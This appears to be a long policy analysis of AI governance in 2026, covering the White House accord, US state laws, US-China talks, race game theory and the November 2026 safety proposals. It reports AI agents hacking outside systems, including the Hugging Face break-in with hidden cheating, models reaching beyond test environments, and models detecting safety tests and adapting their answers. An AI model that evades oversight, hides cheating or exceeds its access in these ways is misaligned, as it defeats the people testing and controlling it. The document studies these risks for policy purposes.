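A ban on using AI to build AI will be difficult to define. AI already writes most of the production code at Google DeepMind, so banning any such use would stop ordinary work at every leading company. A ban limited to research done without humans would be easy to evade, since a company could have an employee approve each step without understanding it. Legislators could instead limit how much AI speeds up research, but that is hard to measure, and METR could only guess how much of the speedup at Anthropic came from AI.

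Enforcement would also be hard because the research happens inside companies. Inspectors could measure the electricity a data center uses, but they would need access to records and staff to learn whether a person or a model had designed an experiment. A narrow ban would therefore still need some of what the larger bill would create, in particular an agency with the right to inspect laboratories.

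### Trump's policy

Trump thinks the greater danger is slowing American companies down. He revoked Biden's reporting rules in January 2025 and did not order a new review of frontier models for national security risks until June 2026. That review is voluntary. Newsday (2026) reported that less than two weeks before the order, he had postponed a signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken the country's technological lead. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico, which called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 "the AI industry's latest victory" against heavier oversight.

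The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said that government should work with innovators, "not stifle them". On September 29, Trump promised never to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. By then OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in and its agents' behavior on government websites, so the summer's incidents had not changed his view of regulation.

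Trump's order that day renaming AI "Super Intelligence" could complicate any later ban. He also asked Congress to write the term into law, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If Congress did so and then passed the Sanders-Casar bill, federal law would apply "Super Intelligence" to ordinary AI such as spam filters, while making it a crime punishable by 20 years in prison to build "Artificial Superintelligence".

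### The White House accord

Trump did accept that the companies needed some controls, provided they applied the controls themselves. The executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with him were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the signatories say every developer of frontier models should have:

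1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors that receives all these reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

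The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The clause on hacking followed disclosures by three signatories. Besides OpenAI's incidents, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a model that reached beyond its test environment.

On paper, the accord addresses loss of control better than a rule that takes effect when a model is released, because its controls apply during training. But it sets no threshold at which a company must stop, and the auditors report to the company's own directors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that some signatories already did part of what the accord calls for.

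Basu writes that, on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report is evidence that internal controls can fail when managers do not listen. An outside auditor and an independent committee might have caught the problem if they had seen the warnings and the directors had been willing to overrule the executives.

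Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. An overseer without legal powers could embarrass a company but could not fine it or stop a training run.

A public promise can have some legal effect even when the agreement containing it has none. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has sued some for breaking their own privacy promises. Someone might make a similar case against a company that advertised outside audits and never held them. But a breach would be hard to prove when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls", and the commission's leaders are Trump's appointees.

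Opinions differed on how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who had signed it, called it only "a start" and said how to handle the risks was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord's balance between regulation and the freedom to innovate, which he said also helps companies improve safety.

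Congress did not pass rules to fill the gap. House Speaker Mike Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### What state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have turned some of the same promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The final text of New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

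| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Safety framework | Companies must publish one and follow it | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
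| Annual independent audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which Governor J. B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and resemble the third layer of the White House accord, except that the law requires them. Their usefulness will depend on what the auditors examine. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own safety framework, a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

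Still, the laws make those frameworks enforceable. California, for example, can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own. But the fines are small. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September, and a $1 million fine, the state maximum for a single violation, is about 0.003% of that. Hawley and Blumenthal's minimum of $1 million a day would exceed that maximum on the second day.

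### How the state laws treat loss of control

SB 53 explicitly covers loss of control. A company's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The causes listed in the law include a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must also cover models used only inside the company, including ones that might get around human oversight. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

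California would therefore have some information about a superintelligence that a company was using in secret, if the company described it honestly. But the state could not order the company to stop. In 2024 California legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 does not require this.

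The duty to report incidents under SB 53 is narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the behavior shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

Under those definitions, OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt. The agents hid their cheating, but they did so during a test of their hacking skills, and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI had designed that test to provoke deception. The agents that collected data from government websites over the summer injured nobody either, so a 72-hour deadline would probably not have made that public before the UN meetings. Legislators could close this gap by requiring reports of near misses, as Guterres proposed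 in November.

The federal government could also block the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress could override all three state laws with a single statute, even without replacing them with anything comparable.

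## China, the United States and the fear of losing a race

A country that limits its own AI companies could hand the lead to one that does not. Representative Casar faced this objection to his bill. President Trump summed up the concern at the United Nations in September 2026, saying "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted by Roll Call. If he is right, a country that adopts limits early bears the burden of them while its rival gains the benefits of superintelligence.

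### The race as a two-player game

Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. If only one races, it wins and gets 4 points, while the other gets −4. If both race, they tie and each gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 2, because they avoid the expense and danger of the contest. The scores are invented, and the American score comes first in each cell.

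| Winning is safe | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | −4, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 2 if China holds back, and 0 instead of −4 if China races. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can put much trust in the other's promise to hold back, since each gains by breaking its word.

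The payoffs in that table apply only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose a superintelligence built by either country has a 25% chance of escaping control, in which case both countries would lose 20 points. A country that races alone then has an expected payoff of (0.75 × 4) − (0.25 × 20) = −2.

| 25% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 2, 2 | −8, −2 |
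| **US races** | −2, −8 | −5, −5 |

If China holds back, the United States should hold back too, because even winning the race would leave it worse off than if neither country raced. The United States still does better to race if China does, since holding back would leave most of the danger in place and lose the race as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. The two countries will both hold back if they trust each other to do so, but without that trust they will race, even though neither wants the result.

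With these scores, each country's choice depends on how confident it is that the other is holding back only once the chance of losing control passes one in twelve, or about 8%.

| Chance that a race ends in loss of control | Confidence needed before holding back is the better choice |
|---|---|
| 5% | No amount is enough |
| 10% | 90% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 17% |

Inspections matter most when the risk is moderate. At a 10% risk, a government would need near certainty about its rival, which only strong verification could provide. A modest amount of trust would be enough if the risk were 50%.

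The two governments may also disagree about how dangerous it would be to win the race. If Washington believes winning is safe, it will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing's best reply is then to race too, even if it puts the risk at 25%. Because one confident government is enough to start a race, evidence of danger that both accept could do more good than a promise not to race.

Holding back alone makes sense under a stronger assumption. Two racing countries might cut more corners than one, raising the chance of disaster. If the risk of disaster is 25% with one country racing and more than 40% with two, the United States should hold back even while China races. Supporters of an unconditional American pause have to believe something like this, that China would be much more careful if it had no competitor.

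### What the game leaves out

A real government can slow down by a few months rather than either race or stop. Trump told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot". If that is true, American companies could use part of that lead for safety work and still finish first. The objection to early limits is much stronger when the two countries are nearly level.

History gives grounds for both the fear of being cheated and the suspicion that this fear is exaggerated. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them in 1972. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union then secretly built a program that employed tens of thousands of people. On the other hand, the scientists who began the Manhattan Project feared a German atomic bomb, but the work continued even after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944,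 that Germany was nowhere near building one.

It is also unclear whether China is racing toward superintelligence or just competing in AI generally. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, with a target of 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. But a month later Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described artificial superintelligence as the company's eventual goal. China's government could stay focused on applying AI in places like factories and hospitals while its companies pursue a goal closer to OpenAI's.

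### China's official position

Chinese official documents have called for human control of AI since well before the incidents of 2026. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Under the initiative, developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and governments should test systems according to their level of risk. It also supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN.

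The same document opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and the use of "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but it plainly describes American limits on chip exports. This complicates any treaty that would control superintelligence by controlling chips, because China would have to accept as a safety measure a kind of restriction it has condemned as coercive.

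In July 2025 China published a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai, three days after the White House published its own plan, titled *Winning the Race*. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China's plan covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use and help for poorer countries as well as safety. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, shared information about threats and a widely accepted framework for testing. The offer had obvious appeal for countries that had no prospect of winning the race, though an organization that spreads AI would not necessarily restrain it.

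The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, deals most directly with loss of control. It warns that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. This is close to the danger Bostrom described in 2014. A second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles and recommended ways to cut off a system in an emergency.

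However, the framework is guidance, and China's binding rules focus on services offered to the public. Measures in force since August 2023 require companies to assess the security of generative AI services that could influence public opinion and to register the algorithms behind them. The measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public, so a Chinese company could run a very capable model internally without falling under them.

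### What China has signed

China has joined broad declarations more readily than agreements on testing.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley plan for governments to help test models, November 2023 | No | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe AI, drafted by the US, March 2024 | Co-sponsor | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds, May 2024 | No | Yes |
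| UN resolution on AI capacity, drafted by China, July 2024 | Yes | Co-sponsor |
| Paris summit statement on inclusive AI, February 2025 | Yes | No |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Not an original signatory | Not an original signatory |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | No | No |

None of these texts binds either country to limit its AI companies. China may be avoiding outside scrutiny, or it may prefer the UN, where every country has a seat, to groups that Western governments organize. The table is consistent with both explanations. It also shows that the United States has moved away from such texts since Trump returned to office, so China's absence alone can't explain the lack of an agreement.

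### Xi's visit to Washington

The Chinese and American presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* Biden's officials had held one meeting on AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024.

Before Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25, American politicians and campaigners asked for much more. Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Roll Call reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI wanted a deal that each side could enforce and verify.

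The leaders agreed to a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to a channel for telling each other about incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for the channel before the leaders met. The summit produced no inspections, standards or limits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

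The two governments did not agree on what to call the subject of their talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". But the Chinese State Council's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither name shows that the governments are discussing superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

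### What an incident channel could do

OpenAI has disclosed that during internal training and testing in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for an attack. A prompt warning from Washington could prevent that dangerous mistake.

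By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what they would do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The US government also cannot report an accident that a company has not told it about, and OpenAI was slow to disclose what its agents did on US government websites.

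The other side also has to answer the phone. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his US counterpart. Regular meetings might make officials more willing to answer. Kelly and colleagues make this argument in their subtitle, writing that the two capitals "need a habit of talking".

### The Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out a fuller agenda on November 10. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects.

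Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. Trump named super intelligence as an area for cooperation, along with farm products and energy. The same day, he told the wider summit that the United States opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

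The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement's scope once as "any military decisions" and once as a "major military operation". The narrower wording would leave out many drone strikes. The Chinese account that Xiong edited does not mention a military agreement. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), nine days after the meeting neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

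One precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is broader. Both are easier to accept than a limit on superintelligence, because a military gives up little by keeping a person in command, while a country might give up a great deal by no longer training its best models.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He was treating rival models as the main danger and American ones as the protection, which is the reasoning of the first game. Trump and Xi are due to meet again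 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The scientists' dialogues

Chinese and Western scientists have gone much further than their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together researchers including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met four times between October 2023 and July 2025 and issued a statement after each meeting.

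At Ditchley Park in England, the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself
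- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The line on cyberattacks concerns what a system can do, even if it has never done it. OpenAI's own assessment of Astra suggests that the model has already crossed that line. The scientists listed this danger about two and a half years earlier, when such a model was hypothetical, but their list did not stop OpenAI from building one.

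In the third statement, issued in Venice in September 2024, the participants asked countries to prepare for advanced AI, whenever it might arrive. They proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on minimum measures, such as registering models and setting tripwires that signal danger. In Shanghai the next July, the participants asked developers to show that a system was safe before deploying it, and governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

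These statements weaken the claim that Chinese and American experts see the risk too differently to cooperate. They are poorer evidence of what either government would accept, because the organizers invited people who already worried about AI, and a professor who signs a statement gives up no advantage. Scientists can still help diplomats by agreeing in advance on shared definitions, which the incident channel lacks.

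### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain a race without relying on trust. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They reject an American crash program to reach superintelligence first, because China would notice it and respond. They also reject a voluntary halt that nobody could verify.

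"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that countries have a reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it, in which case everyone might die. They also have the means, since a frontier project needs huge data centers, a lot of electricity and many employees. Spies could steal its plans, hackers could quietly spoil training runs, and missiles could destroy the buildings as a last resort. A government that expects this response has less reason to begin. The paper calls the result "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

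The first table shows why this could work even on leaders who think winning is safe and don't fear losing control of a superintelligence. Suppose China holds back but could try to wreck an American project, which would return both countries to 0 if it succeeded. If China has a more than 50% chance of succeeding, the United States can expect less than 2 points from racing and does better to hold back.

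China would also have to be willing to attack, and a reprisal could harm it far more than losing the race would. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A country that suffers a nuclear attack can still retaliate, so neither side has to shoot first. But sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which in a crisis rewards the government that acts earliest, perhaps on poor information.

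Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a country watching a rival's chips and data centers could miss an advance in algorithms. A government might overlook a dangerous project or sabotage a harmless one. Recursive self-improvement would make detection in time even harder, because the decisive work could take place within a few weeks in a data center that looked the same from outside.

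Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Iran took only about a year to replace the roughly 1,000 centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked. A bombed data center takes longer to rebuild, but a developer that has kept a copy of its model elsewhere loses much less. The threat of sabotage would encourage governments to hide and scatter their computers, which would make later inspection harder.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect knowledge or exact red lines, and that critics should compare it with the alternatives. That is a fair answer to people who prefer an unrestrained race, but it is less persuasive to those who prefer a verified agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends clearer warnings about what would provoke an attack, data centers far from cities, and inspections, all of which need some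 cooperation from the rival. The two governments would have to discuss these measures through something like the dialogue they set up in September, which so far has no published rule for when one side should contact the other.

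## The safety measures in the November 2026 proposals and whether they work

In November 2026, while American and Chinese officials were still deciding when to warn each other about AI accidents, others proposed ways to prevent them. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration, OpenAI and Anthropic each published proposals for the whole industry, and Britain announced what it would seek as president of the G20 in 2027. These plans rely on much the same measures: testing models before release, letting outsiders evaluate them, monitoring them in use, shutting them down if necessary, and reporting incidents. The measures have caught serious failures in current models, but several would probably not work on a superintelligence.

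### The Paris Declaration

The signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, holding everyone involved in AI accountable according to their role, and sharing information about incidents. In the text published by Government.nl, they also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Countries that cannot test models themselves could then read what others had found.

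Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. They promised to install shutdown mechanisms, but only for models within their control. That excludes downloaded copies of open models, such as those that Mistral AI, a signatory, has released. The developers acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from such copies but made no specific promise to prevent it.

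Governments promised less, and their only firm separate commitment was to give whistleblowers secure and confidential ways to raise concerns. They recognized that laws are needed to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, but did not commit to passing any. All the signatories agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize. How demanding that promise is depends on how strict a country's standards are, and it means little where there are none.

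The Dutch government's page lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the day after the signing, listed six countries and ten companies. It left out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and included the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The French presidency published the text under a different title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

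US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions without signing. Google and Meta did not sign either.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organize the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the declaration is weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. The complaint is justified, because two companies could both keep every promise in the text while one released a model the other considered intolerably dangerous. A common framework for evaluation could eventually supply such limits, but the signatories set no date for finishing it.

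### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI's post of November 30 goes further than the Paris text in accepting that some systems may be too capable to build for now. Altman and Brockman argue that alignment is not enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). For example, if a government asked a superintelligence to redesign the tax system, it might do so faithfully but produce a plan so complicated that officials could only approve it on trust.

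The November 2026 proposals set out two principles. The first is that developers should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can tell what their models are doing. If they no longer could, they would have to stop and strengthen their safeguards.

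According to Constantin, OpenAI wants these rules to be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. The company says its September training pause came "at a real competitive cost". But its post gives no number for the first limit, names nobody to check compliance, and sets no penalty for ignoring the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

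That is too dismissive, since a developer that really stopped at the first threshold would be accepting a serious restriction. But the post doesn't specify who decides when to loosen the moving limit, and whoever does will largely decide what it allows. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders at least proposed an international agency to inspect developers. They lacked a unit for measuring capability then, and they now think they have found one.

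### Perplexity as a measure of capability

The unit is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* words that actually followed:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*)

If a model gives three successive correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. Its typical probability was 1/4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A model with a typical probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. A perfect predictor would score 1, but this is unattainable on ordinary text because nobody can always know what a writer will put next.

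A lower score therefore means a better model, and a limit on capability would take the form of a minimum score. If developers set the minimum at 4, for instance, none of them could train a model that scored 3.9 until they had shown that their safeguards were good enough. (Real models read tokens rather than whole words, and these numbers are only examples.)

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the case for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), eight days before the company's post. He argued that training a model to predict text produces most of its intelligence, and that other methods mainly make use of intelligence the model already has. This is plausible because good prediction can require understanding. For example, a model may have to work out the mathematics to predict the next line of a proof. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors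 judge the company's progress.

A limit on perplexity, unlike a compute threshold, would not weaken as developers learned to train equally good models with less computation. Developers can also forecast a model's perplexity before a large training run. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's score from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for limits on the pace of AI and urged other companies to publish their scores.

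### What perplexity could miss

The score measures a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't reflect what developers add later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In between, the company made its models far more useful by training them further and teaching them to reason at length. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

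Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure this gap. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, newer ones did better on a broad index of capabilities. Their scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into methods the cap did not cover.

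Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because their models may split text into tokens differently. One model might treat "sunflower" as a single token and give it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another might split it into "sun" and "flower" and give each a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of only 2, even though both models predicted the whole word equally well. Researchers can correct for this by scoring each character instead of each token. They would also need a shared test passage that no company had used in training, because a model can memorize its training text.

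No one knows which abilities will appear at which perplexity score. A regulator could set a minimum perplexity and later discover that a model still above it could carry out serious cyberattacks. Perplexity is therefore more useful for limiting the pace of development than for deciding whether a particular model is safe. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic prefers tests of specific capabilities.

### Anthropic's call for a federal law

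Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a competing plan on the same day as OpenAI. It differs mainly in asking Congress to enforce the rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators embedded in companies, with access like an employee's
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
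- wider control over the pace of frontier development

Amodei's proposals became stricter over the year. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wanted binding tests and audits modeled on those in aviation. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had concluded that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

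Anthropic has begun to apply some of these measures to itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

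The waiting period would slow a company only slightly. If a company trained such a model every two months, it would lose at most about a quarter of each cycle, and its staff could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The six-week delay matters more, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both measures are voluntary. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks when it announced them, and its shareholders may come to question delays that rivals do not share. That is a good reason for Amodei to want a law. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

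### Britain's plan for the G20

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would rest on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
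3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves purposes like science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham is also offering other countries the institute's expertise, which would help governments that have no testers of their own.

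The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China both belong to it. But its members decide by consensus, so either country could block the compact. At the UN in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump spoke there against such rules, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. A text that both the United States and China accept will probably focus more on sharing information than on limits.

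### Testing before release

Testers look for dangerous abilities and dangerous tendencies. They measure what a model can do by giving it tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and counting its successes. They study how it tends to behave by putting it in situations where it could cheat, lie or exceed its instructions. Both kinds of test require access to the model before customers get it, often with its safeguards switched off, and enough time for the results to affect the release.

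Tests of behavior are reliable only if the model acts during them as it would in ordinary use. OpenAI says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

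The results could still be accurate, because a model may behave normally even when it considers that it might be in a test. But the figure means they might prove little. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and see no bad behavior. If every run is informative, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time. But if the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does, only 40 runs are informative. The testers can then be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test.

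More realistic tests help, since a model can recognise a test from inconsistent data or an odd reply from a simulated tool. But realism can be dangerous. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. The agents had internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would. The institute paused its riskiest tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls, live monitoring and review of test design that the institute introduced before resuming most of its evaluations around the start of October. The Hugging Face intrusion had also started during a test, so testers now need strong containment to study a model's capabilities safely.

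### Independent evaluation

A company that tests its own model has a financial reason to interpret the results favorably. Independent evaluators do not have that reason if the company neither controls their pay nor chooses what they see. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

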